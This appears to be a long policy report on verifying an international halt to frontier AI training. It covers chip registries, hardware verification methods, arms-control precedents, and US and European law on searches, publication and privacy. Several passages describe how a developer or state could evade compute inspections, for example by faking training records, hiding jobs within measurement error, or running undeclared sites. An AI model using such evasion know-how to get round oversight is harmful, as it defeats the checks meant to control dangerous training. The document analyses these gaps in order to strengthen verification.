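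But the leaders' advantage protects people only from dangers that a stronger AI can counter, such as attacks on software. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very capable model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a weaker one. Training compute is also a poor measure of this danger. AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures, took only about 10²⁰ FLOP to train, a hundredth of the amount at which MIRI's draft would start to require permission.

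A halt would also reduce the leading companies' advantage. Pilz and colleagues describe performance ceilings, points beyond which better training no longer helps much, so smaller developers catch up. A legal limit would have a similar effect, because leading companies could not build stronger models while anyone who ignored the law could still approach their level. The halt would give governments time to improve vaccines, air filters and computer security, but without the help of ever stronger general-purpose AI. How well this works depends on whether the research restrictions slow evaders for long enough.

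### When developers publish the weights

The times in the table apply to people who train a model themselves. If a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone else can skip the training. Barnett thinks it very likely that a catastrophically dangerous model could run on an unmonitored cluster, and the memory of current chips suggests that he is right. The largest cluster that MIRI's draft would leave unregistered, sixteen H100s with 80 gigabytes each, has 1.28 terabytes of memory, which is enough to hold any of the top open models. Halving the limit to eight chips would make this harder, but developers can compress models to fit in less memory.

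Open models have recently been close behind closed ones. A model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its weights, nearly matched OpenAI's closed o1 within months and with less training compute, possibly with the help of distillation. Benchmarks may understate the gap, because developers can tune a model to do well on tests. If the lag is six months and algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for training threefold each year, that compute would fall by a factor of only 1.7 during the lag. But publishing an equivalent model would let anyone with a small cluster use the capability immediately.

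A ban on publishing dangerous model weights would restrict only the few developers able to train such models, and they could still sell access through their own servers. It would delay the spread of these models while intruding on far fewer people than controls on small computers would. But the ban has to come before the weights are published, because afterwards governments would have to control every machine able to run the model. Companies and governments would also have to guard the weights against theft.

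### Acting early or waiting for evidence

The longer governments wait, the more they will know about the danger, but the more people they will have to control. If a dangerous model takes 10,000 chips today and the number needed falls by a factor of three each year, it would take 41 chips in five years. If the number falls by a factor of six each year, it would take only one or two. By then a disaster might have convinced everyone that controls were necessary, but rules for large data centres would no longer be enough.

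Barnett favours acting early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they can't tell what a model will be able to do until they train it. He recommends starting with measures that wouldn't stop development. New chips would have to report their location to work, and small buyers would rent computing power over the internet instead of owning it. Companies would have to tell governments about their models' capabilities, any accidents and their stocks of hardware.

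Not knowing where the danger begins also makes it hard to justify a ban. Governments that stopped training too early would give up medical and economic benefits, perhaps for nothing, and voters might ignore a later warning with better evidence behind it. This objection is weaker against Barnett's first steps, which would give up much less and produce some of the missing evidence. The uncertainty is also a reason to decide in advance what evidence would justify a halt, since companies will have more money at stake by the time that evidence appears.

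Early controls might not stay narrow. If governments limited only compute, they would have to extend monitoring to smaller clusters every few years or accept that the limit would eventually fail. To inspect only large sites for decades, they would also have to slow the research that makes small sites dangerous, by restricting from the beginning what some scientists may work on.

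## Can compliance be checked without watching people?

If controls on AI have to cover smaller computers every few years, it matters a lot what inspectors see when they check one. In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018) worried that technology might one day let anyone destroy the world with just one person's share of humanity's resources. He thought society would have to change significantly to cope, but he wanted governments to watch equipment rather than people.

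AI chips suit this approach better than anything else that goes into AI. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, compares the inputs to AI by how specialised they are and how much space they take up. High-end chips are specialised and fill large buildings. Algorithms and data take up almost no space, electricity has many other uses, and researchers don't spend all their time on AI. Inspectors would therefore see less of other people's business by counting chips than by tracking any other input.

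Chips also come from very few places. TSMC has a near-monopoly on advanced processors, and *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need. The chips also use a lot of power. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts day and night. But a data centre may hold company secrets and millions of private conversations with chatbots, and an inspector who could read all of that would be watching people.

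### One question, one answer

In his 2018 talk *The future of surveillance*, Ben Garfinkel describes two outcomes to avoid, one in which governments violate people's privacy and answer to nobody, and another in which they watch too little to prevent a serious attack. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), by Andrew Trask, Garfinkel and others, argues that new technical tools can improve both privacy and security by controlling precisely who learns what, although people often assume that gaining one means losing some of the other. In an inspection, both sides would agree on a question beforehand, and the inspector would learn only the answer. Similarly, an airport sniffer dog can alert officers to explosives in a suitcase without anyone reading the letters inside.

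For AI, the question might be whether a data centre has trained a model above the legal limit. Two tools help to answer it privately. One is a hash, a short code calculated from a file. Any change to the file changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the file. An owner who hands over the hash can keep the file secret but can't substitute a different file later. The other tool is confidential computing, a feature of some chips that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without showing the data to each other. The UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

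### What each method reveals and hides

**Location checks** measure how long a chip takes to reply to a message from a server in a known place. The chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how measurements from several servers narrow down the location. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. The inspector learns roughly where the chip is, but not what it is computing.

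Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, rate these checks as highly effective and not invasive, and think the United States could introduce them in about a year. The checks don't work well for chips in transit or in a warehouse, so inspectors still have to visit some sites. Inspectors can also be deceived. In 2026, American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server company Super Micro of smuggling servers to China and showing inspectors non-working replicas with fake serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald advise inspectors to check that the equipment runs.

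**Training records** show what the chips did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights, and that developers keep enough information to prove how they produced those weights. An inspector can then pick two consecutive snapshots at random and repeat the training between them. If the result matches the later snapshot, that part of the record is probably accurate.

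A dishonest developer could try to fake a training record, for example by using code that ignores the data and loads weights prepared earlier. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring random starting weights and a random order of data, and checking that the model remembers its most recent data best, as real models do. Researchers have tested these defences only a little. Even an honest record may not match exactly when the training is rerun, because chips can round numbers differently each time. If the check runs on a computer that both sides have secured, the inspector needs to learn only whether the record passed.

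**Sealed monitoring devices** measure the chips from outside. A power meter shows how hard the chips are working without revealing any data, but only roughly, because the useful share of a chip's capacity can range from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent. Devices on the cables between chips would show much more, though the most revealing ones would require manufacturers to redesign the connections. A single device could also fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds or less, so it would have to store only samples.

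*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring only the cables that connect a cluster to the outside world. A device sends the inspector a hash of everything that enters or leaves, while the owner keeps the contents. It also removes places where someone could hide a message, such as the exact timing of the data. The owner can see everything the device sends the inspector and so check that it sends only hashes. This would make it hard to send a secretly trained model out through the cables, though it wouldn't directly stop the training.

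**Chips that enforce limits** would block forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. They could reveal very little, because a chip that can't be used to break the rules needs less monitoring. But a rival that issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement, or letting the owner's country issue the licences while the rival only observes. They also warn that making chips tamper-proof is a major unsolved problem.

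AI inspectors could investigate more flexibly than a fixed list of tests allows. Human experts can also follow up a suspicious result, but they would remember any secrets they saw. An AI could examine the model inside a sealed computer and report a verdict, and its operators could then erase its memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that rival countries might build such an "evaluations bot" together, though they would have to be confident that it was competent and that nobody had sabotaged it. If the verdict were only "no", the accused country would not know what was wrong, so Baker and colleagues consider letting auditors pass on a small, fixed amount of extra information.

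### One inspection from start to finish

Suppose the United States declares a cluster of 10,000 H100s and says the cluster only runs existing chatbots. China wants to confirm that nobody has used it to train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft agreement, but the United States doesn't want China to see its models.

Chinese inspectors visit the site, compare the serial numbers with the declaration and check that a random sample of the chips works. They also look for hidden rooms and undeclared cables. Both sides examine the monitoring devices and take some apart, in case China has hidden spying equipment in them or the Americans have found a way to disable them.

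For the next month, the operator keeps a record of every job, including the model, the input and the output. The devices send China a hash of each record, and meters log how much power the chips use. At the end of the month, China picks some of the hashes at random, and the operator has to produce the original records. It can't alter them undetected, because they would no longer match the hashes.

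The operator loads these records onto a small separate cluster in a guarded room. China supplies and secures the computers, so it can trust the result. The Americans control the doors and cables, so only the agreed result can leave. The computers rerun the jobs and check that the outputs match and that no job was forbidden training.

China doesn't need to check many records. Cankaya and colleagues note that if a fraction p of the records is false, k random checks find at least one false record with probability

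1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

MIRI estimates that this cluster would reach the limit in 28 hours, or about 4 per cent of the month. If the operator disguised those 28 hours as chatbot work, about 4 per cent of the records would be false, assuming each record covered the same amount of computing. A hundred checks would then have a 98 per cent chance of catching at least one false record. If the operator spread the training over a year, only 0.3 per cent of the records would be false, and it would take about 1,000 checks to have a 96 per cent chance of catching one. The number of checks needed depends on the share of records that are false, not on the total number of records.

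The operator could instead leave the training out of the records. The declared jobs would account for only 96 per cent of the work the chips had done, but China might not notice the gap, because ordinary inefficiency could explain it. Baker and colleagues think external measurements are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a significant margin of error.

If everything matches, China learns where the cluster is, how many chips it has, roughly how much power it uses and that it passed the check. China doesn't see the model weights or the users' questions. If the result is unclear, China can ask for an explanation, then for a more intrusive check or a temporary shutdown.

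The users do lose some privacy, because the operator has to store conversations it might otherwise have deleted, in case China picks them for inspection. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping them for only a few days, or keeping only a small random sample that the inspector selects by hash.

### How the methods combine

Baker and colleagues divide verification into four tasks. Inspectors have to confirm that the declared work is what the owner says it is, that it follows the rules, that declared clusters do no undeclared work, and that there are no undeclared clusters. A country that wants to cheat will exploit whichever task the inspectors do worst. If they are 95 per cent likely to catch false records but only 20 per cent likely to find a secret site, it will build a secret site.

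To make this harder, Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks. The table summarises their assessment, which is from 2025.

| Layer | What it does | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of their own work | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
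| Sensors | Compare power use and other measurements with the declared work | Some technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Let staff report violations confidentially | Ready to use, but effectiveness unclear |
| Interviews | Question staff about the declared work | Simple and well established, but people may lie |
| National intelligence | Looks for violations without the owner's help | Already in use, but other countries can't easily check its findings |

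If each of the six layers independently had a 50 per cent chance of catching a violation, together they would catch it about 98 per cent of the time. In practice, a government determined to cheat would try to defeat several layers at once, perhaps with a small and loyal team. But each layer it had to defeat would involve more people who might reveal the violation.

The three layers that countries could use soonest are the ones that rely on people, so for now states can't check compliance by watching equipment alone. But states would question far fewer people than the High-tech Panopticon would monitor. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to its first Gemini models, though these lists leave out many data-centre workers and suppliers. States could also limit their questions to a narrow, agreed subject. Better lie detectors would make interviews more reliable, but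 Baker and colleagues don't recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

They don't estimate a total cost. Storing users' data would add only about 0.01 per cent to the cost of processing it, but replacing insecure hardware could be very expensive. Four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. By comparison, they report that one promising family of monitoring devices received $4.1 million in funding in 2024.

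Work published in 2026 shows uneven progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes physical inspections as possible now, but quotes Brundage and colleagues' judgement that the most demanding audits, including destructive tests of hardware and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Cankaya and colleagues have designed their device but not built it. They think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months, but it would only collect the evidence, and other equipment would have to repeat the jobs and judge whether they were legal. Location checks are closer to use, although the American agency that enforces chip export rules has a small budget and outdated technology.

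### What the checks would miss

Baker and colleagues designed their system for activities that use thousands of chips for several months, but MIRI's draft is much stricter. A 1 per cent error at a site with 100,000 chips could hide the work of 1,000, enough by MIRI's estimate to pass the training limit in 12 days. The more private methods are therefore better suited to overseeing large projects than to enforcing a near-total halt. Until they become more precise, a halt would still need the on-site inspectors proposed in MIRI's draft.

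None of this helps with a site that inspectors don't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but found the buildings that house only 15 per cent. Epoch AI was looking only for large, visible sites, so intelligence services could do better. Even so, the paper estimates that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for, enough for 100 clusters of 10,000.

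Small data centres are hard to spot because their cooling equipment looks ordinary. A site with 10,000 H100s needs large cooling units that look out of place on a building of its size, while one with 1,000 can use the same kind as a supermarket or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that level. Four is a tiny sample, but the result is consistent with the difference in cooling equipment. Even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape detection if a government deliberately hid it. Tracking new chips from the factory would at least limit the search to chips already sold.

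Chip checks can't enforce MIRI's research bans either, so officials would still have to monitor some people. The checks also can't show whether a permitted model is safe. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can confirm, while nobody has a comparable way to detect harmful AI behaviour before it happens. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) adds that forbidden computing leaves no physical trace that distinguishes it from permitted computing. These problems are serious for any rule that allows only safe models, but they matter less for a limit on training compute, because inspectors can check records and count operations without judging what the model might do.

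Both sides would also have to trust the hardware, and its security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip that had a high official certification. Intel reported 55 newly discovered vulnerabilities in 2024 in the features that on-chip checks would rely on, counting both its own versions and AMD's. Ilhan and colleagues conclude in a 2026 survey that no single technique can reliably rule out sabotage by a highly capable state. Cankaya and colleagues, who cite the survey, respond by avoiding any processor that both countries would have to trust. That protects the monitoring device, but someone still has to guard the building so that nobody carries the model out on a drive.

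Finally, governments could use the same equipment to enforce other rules. Baker and colleagues' examples include limits on military AI and a requirement that widely used models be truthful. A government could just as easily search users' prompts for criticism of its leaders, and the inspector would still learn only the result. Structured transparency hides only the information that the authorities don't ask for, so it protects citizens only if they have some control over what the authorities may ask.

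## Have states accepted inspections this intrusive, and would the law allow them?

Inspectors' powers depend on treaties and on each country's domestic law. States have inspected one another's weapons for decades, though not often. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts over a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. Outside the nuclear field, it finds only two major ones since the Second World War, the Chemical Weapons Convention and a now-lapsed treaty on conventional forces in Europe.

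### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, the American Acheson–Lilienthal report proposed that an international authority own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used to make bombs. A history from Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee, notes that the report described inspection and policing as poor means of control, although the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) relies on them today. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan to the United Nations, added penalties that no member of the Security Council could veto.

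Under the plan, the United States would have given up its bombs in stages, with each stage following the matching international controls. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb before any serious talks, and neither side changed its position in six months. Soviet diplomats also refused to give up their veto and argued, in Time magazine's summary, that inspection was incompatible with national security. A UN commission approved the plan in late December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the Soviet Union could still veto it in the Security Council, and the Department of Energy's *International Control* describes the plan as a dead letter by early 1947.

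Soviet archives show that Moscow did not reject every form of inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes how a scientific adviser warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose verification altogether. Stalin then approved a counter-proposal for permanent inspection bodies under the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In August 1945, he had already begun a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. Andrei Gromyko, who led the Soviet side in the talks, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up.

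China might see an American proposal to halt AI similarly, because it would preserve America's lead. The comparison isn't exact, since China already has models close to the best and would keep them, whereas the Soviet Union had no bomb. But the order of steps would still matter, because China would probably refuse to admit inspectors while American companies kept training models.

### Nuclear safeguards after Iraq

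The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and requires its other members to accept IAEA inspections. For two decades the inspectors mostly checked material that governments had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly working on a bomb, partly in other buildings on the same site.

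Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the Security Council gave them the right to go anywhere. Even then, Iraqi guards fired warning shots as inspectors photographed trucks carrying away equipment for enriching uranium.

In 1997 the IAEA introduced the Additional Protocol to make secret nuclear programmes easier to detect. Countries that accept it must declare much more, from uranium mines to workshops that make centrifuge parts. They must also let inspectors look for undeclared work, usually on 24 hours' notice, and test dust for traces of nuclear material. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but it is voluntary, and Brazil has stayed out, partly to protect its centrifuge designs. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges behind panels, and the IAEA eventually agreed to let it keep parts of them hidden.

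States therefore accepted broader inspections after a scandal, which gives hope that an accident would change minds about AI. But the inspectors with the strongest powers were inspecting a defeated country, and the treaty requires the five recognised nuclear powers to accept very little inspection. Those five include the United States and China, the countries that matter most for AI, and a halt would require both to accept more than they have usually asked of others.

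### The 1987 missile treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty is a better precedent, because two rivals inspected each other. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and had eliminated nearly 2,700 by 1991. Inspectors counted the missiles, watched their destruction and could at first make up to 20 short-notice visits a year. After they named a site, the host country had nine hours to take them there.

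Each side also stationed up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories for 13 years. The Soviet factory, at Votkinsk in Russia, still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors could X-ray the containers leaving the plant to check whether a banned missile was inside, without learning the full design. Checking whether a data centre is running a model or training one poses a similar problem.

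Much of the resistance came from the United States, which had itself demanded inspections of any suspicious place at any time. When Mikhail Gorbachev's government accepted intrusive inspection, American intelligence agencies and arms companies realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States, and the American government settled for a list of agreed sites.

The treaty succeeded partly because missiles are large and easy to count, and partly because both countries gave up only one class of missile and kept plenty of other nuclear weapons. A halt to AI would require both to give up further progress in a technology they expect to shape their whole economies. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. The United States accused Russia in 2014 of testing a banned missile, and left the treaty in 2019. A halt to AI that lasted for decades would need inspections for just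 as long.

### Private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets international inspectors into private factories. American chemical manufacturers helped design the inspections and supported ratification. Opponents in the Senate feared that foreign inspectors would steal trade secrets and search companies without good reason.

Congress passed a law in 1998 that, as the Department of Commerce's *Chemical Weapons Convention regulations* explain, lets the government require private firms to file declarations and admit inspectors. It also attached conditions, which are now in the U.S. Code:

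- The owner may refuse consent for any reason or none, and the government then needs a warrant.
- For a routine visit, an administrative warrant is enough. The government must show that the plant is subject to inspection and that the inspectors chose it by the agreed procedure, but it doesn't need to suspect the owner of anything.
- For a challenge inspection of a suspected site, the government needs a criminal warrant based on probable cause.
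- When the government seeks a warrant for a plant in the less dangerous categories, it must show that the visit would not bring the year's routine inspections in the country above 20.
- Inspectors may not see pricing, personnel or research data unless the convention requires it, and no sample may leave the United States for analysis.
- The President may refuse any inspection that he thinks may threaten national security.

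The President's power to refuse inspections seems to conflict with the convention, which gives members no right to refuse a challenge inspection. This has not led to a confrontation, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, even though members accused one another of cheating.

Similar conditions could seriously weaken an AI agreement. The ban on seeing research data might let a company withhold the training code that MIRI's draft treaty would require it to submit. The President could also close a military data centre to inspectors, or a private one if he considered its work vital to national defence. A judge would need probable cause before a challenge inspection, but the evidence might be an intercepted message that an intelligence service didn't want to reveal. Judges can act within hours in urgent cases, so the 24-hour deadline in MIRI's draft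 is feasible, but only if the government has evidence to show.

### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no system for checking compliance. Whitehair and Brugger, in *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, recount that in 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it. The talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the chairman's draft.

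Speakers for over 50 of the roughly 55 states involved had just endorsed that draft as the basis for an agreement, according to Pearson, Dando and Sims in *Compounding the Error in Rejecting the Composite Protocol*. Their support may have been partly for show. The Acronym Institute reported suspicions that some delegations were backing the draft to look good because they expected the United States to reject it.

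Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, gave his government's reasons in the *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001). He said the chemical treaty was the wrong model. Companies make the precursors of chemical weapons in a limited number of plants, which are easy to recognise because the materials are toxic and corrosive, so failing to declare one is suspicious in itself. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be used for weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands or tens of thousands of relevant sites, which changed often. At 20 visits a year, inspectors would need 500 years to see 10,000 sites once.

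Mahley also wanted to protect trade secrets and American research on defences against biological weapons. A factory's capacity might reveal the size of its market, and the layout of its equipment might reveal how it kept costs down. The draft let companies hide this information, but he objected that doing so would make them look guilty, and that rivals could exploit this with false accusations. Some other delegations wanted to remove the protection for commercial secrets and to end separate export controls, so the talks might well have failed even without the American refusal.

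Mahley's argument about numbers is sound, even though a government with secrets to protect has a motive to say that inspection wouldn't work. He also said that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not have given useful and complete information, so giving inspectors stronger powers would not have solved the problem.

### Whether AI is more like missiles or biology

States have accepted intrusive inspections when the forbidden activity needed large, recognisable equipment, inspectors could check for it without learning everything else, and the most powerful members got similar terms or an exemption. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), a study of nuclear, chemical and biological agreements and export controls, also concludes that an agreement has to balance transparency against privacy.

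Large data centres meet the first two conditions fairly well. If every site held 10,000 chips, the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips would fill about 2,000 sites, which inspectors could manage. At 100 chips per site, they would fill about 200,000, more than the upper end of Mahley's figure for American biological facilities. As algorithmic progress makes smaller clusters dangerous, verifying an AI agreement will become less like inspecting chemical plants and more like inspecting biology laboratories. Verifying restrictions on research is already closer to inspecting biology laboratories, because scientists can do some of the research almost anywhere.

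Unlike missile inspectors, AI inspectors would also have to protect the privacy of millions of customers, which makes the law on searches, speech and privacy relevant. Chinese courts cannot strike down a law for violating the constitution, so domestic law would limit inspections mainly in the United States and Europe.

### Searches and property in American law

A treaty doesn't override the American Constitution, so inspections in the United States would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant based on probable cause, but the Supreme Court has been less strict about routine inspections. In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), it allowed judges to issue warrants for them based on a neutral plan, such as visiting every building in an area. Congress followed this approach for chemical plants.

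In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the Court went further and let officials inspect "closely regulated" businesses without a warrant. But in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), it said it had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and car junkyards) and refused to add hotels. A court might add large data centres, but a law that provided for warrants would be legally safer.

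Personal data has stronger protection, even when a company holds it. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), police investigating a robbery had asked Google which phones had been within 150 metres of a credit union around the time of the crime. The Supreme Court ruled by six votes to three that obtaining even two hours of this location data was a search. The government had argued that users gave up their privacy by sharing their location with Google, as courts have held for bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Court held that location records reveal far more, and that people don't really choose to share them when phones are indispensable. It did not decide whether the police's warrant was valid, and NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether police can write a valid warrant of this kind.

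The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule to raisins, so it would probably apply to chips. At $30,000 each, a million seized H100s would cost the government $30 billion. Forbidding owners to use their chips for certain training would probably cost much less. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Court denied compensation to a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value when the state banned alcohol. MIRI's draft would mostly leave the chips with their owners, which reduces the compensation the government might owe.

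Data-centre owners might also demand payment for having inspectors permanently on their premises. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by giving union organisers a right to enter it. But it also said that a government may generally require access for health and safety inspections as a condition of a permit. Congress could therefore make owners' claims less likely to succeed by licensing large data centres and making inspection a condition of the licence.

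### Publication and code

The First Amendment protects speech, and courts are especially hostile to prior restraint, which means forbidding a publication before it appears. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop the *New York Times* from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Under the test that lawyers take from the case, a court may forbid publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" harm to the country or its people.

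Nuclear weapons are a partial exception. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about their design is secret from the moment anyone creates it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article that it said revealed the secret of the hydrogen bomb. A federal court ordered it not to, reasoning that the freedom to publish does not extend to information that could endanger life itself. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the legal obstacles to AI controls, points out that the Supreme Court has never ruled on this kind of automatic secrecy.

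Computer code can also count as speech. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle. According to the forum post *Restricting dangerous research*, the State Department classed it as a munition and told him to register as an arms dealer and get an export licence. Bernstein sued and won. The appeals court distinguished source code, which programmers read, from object code, which only instructs a machine. The government relaxed its rules before a higher court could settle the question, so the decision doesn't bind other courts.

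Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because engineers write and discuss them, but not model weights, which nobody reads as an expression of ideas. If they are right, a ban on releasing dangerous weights would be much easier to defend than a ban on publishing the algorithms used to train them. They also note an opposing argument that a language model's function is itself expressive and so can't be separated from speech.

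### Necessity and proportionality in Europe

European judges ask whether an intrusion has a clear legal basis, serves a legitimate aim, is necessary and does no more harm than the aim justifies. The Court of Justice of the European Union applies these tests to EU law, and the European Court of Human Rights applies them in 46 countries, including Britain.

The EU's Court of Justice has repeatedly restricted the storage of everyone's communications records. In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014), it struck down an EU law that made telephone and internet companies keep these records for between six months and two years. The records showed whom people contacted, when and from where, but not what they said. The law covered even people with no link to any crime. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the court allowed an exception when a country faces a serious threat to national security that is genuine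 and either present or foreseeable. Such storage must be temporary, and a court or independent body must be able to review it.

The Strasbourg court has been more tolerant of bulk interception, in which intelligence agencies collect large volumes of communications and search them. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), it accepted that states may do this if they have safeguards at every stage, including independent approval at the start. It still ruled against Britain, partly because a minister had approved the warrants instead of an independent body.

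European law therefore allows some mass monitoring, but governments must keep justifying it. This would be a problem for an AI halt meant to last for decades. To renew an emergency measure, a government would have to show each time that the threat was still real, and if the halt was working, there might be little new evidence of the threat.

### Would a chip registry stand?

No court has ruled on a chip registry, a ban on publishing AI research or the scanning of everyone's devices, so their legality can only be inferred from other cases.

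Courts in both the United States and Europe would probably uphold a registry of data-centre chips. In *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974), the Supreme Court upheld a law that requires banks to keep records and report large transactions. A list of who owns which chips is more like those records than like a record of where a person's phone has been. The chemical weapons law also shows that Congress can make private firms declare their equipment. Mark and Scher stress that Congress would have to pass a new law for AI controls on this scale, because courts are unlikely to let an agency claim such powers under an old one.

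Scientific American's *Does the First Amendment Confer a ‘Right to Compute’?* is about whether government limits on computing might violate the right to free speech. That objection would be stronger against a cap on training than against a registry, because a registry doesn't stop anyone from computing.

In Europe, a registry would have to be confidential. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down a rule that opened registers of companies' real owners to the general public, but it didn't object to the authorities using them. European human rights law gives companies' premises some privacy protection, though less than homes, so inspections would need limits and some review by a court.

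The registry would be harder to defend in court if it expanded. If chips in household computers had to report their location, the registry would start to reveal where individuals lived and travelled, and *Chatrie* would be a serious obstacle. It would also be harder to defend if officials recorded what users did with the chips.

### Would a research ban stand?

It is doubtful that a general ban on publishing AI research would be legal in the United States. Mark and Scher expect courts to treat enforcing AI secrecy as a prior restraint, which the government could defend only with hard evidence. That evidence would be harder to provide than in the *Progressive* case, where judges knew what a hydrogen bomb could do, because nobody can yet demonstrate a superintelligence. A paper that makes training 10 per cent cheaper doesn't cause immediate harm by itself. Many such papers together might, but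 the test applies to each publication separately.

Mark and Scher's doubts carry some weight because Scher works for MIRI, which wants research restrictions. But *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) presents its analysis as a starting point on a subject outside the MIRI team's expertise.

Narrower rules have a better chance:

- **Secrecy agreements.** The government can enforce promises of silence by its own employees, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Snepp v. United States* (1980), and could make secrecy a condition of working on a government project.
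- **Patent secrecy.** Officials can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, and the law allows the inventor to claim compensation. The annotated treaty from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies notes that the government has issued hundreds of these orders for cryptography.
- **Limits on helping particular groups.** In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful ways of settling disputes. A ban on helping a foreign superintelligence project might survive for similar reasons, but the ruling concerned work with named groups, not publication to the world.
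- **Licences to release models.** Mark and Scher think these could survive with clear standards, quick decisions, access to the courts and a duty on the government to justify each refusal.

These rules wouldn't stop an independent scientist from publishing a better training method, which is what a full research ban is meant to prevent. A ban would also be hard to enforce quickly enough. The injunction against *The Progressive* became useless once somebody else published similar information.

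European governments might have slightly more freedom to block publication. The European Court of Human Rights permits prior restraint but examines it very carefully. In 1991 it accepted British injunctions against newspapers that wanted to print material from *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoirs, but only for the period before the book came out in the United States. A ban on publishing a specific dangerous method might therefore be lawful as long as the method was still secret.

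The Netherlands has tried something similar in biology. In 2012 it made the virologist Ron Fouchier get an export licence before he published research on making bird flu more transmissible. He applied under protest and received the licence. A court upheld the requirement in 2013, but in 2015 an appeals court set the ruling aside without deciding whether the licence was required.

### Would device scanning stand?

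Compulsory scanning of everyone's computers would probably fail in both places. In *Riley v. California* (2014), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to search even an arrested person's phone. Scanning everyone would mean searching millions of people who aren't suspected of anything. Making the manufacturer run the scan wouldn't avoid the problem, because the Fourth Amendment also applies to searches that private companies carry out on the government's orders.

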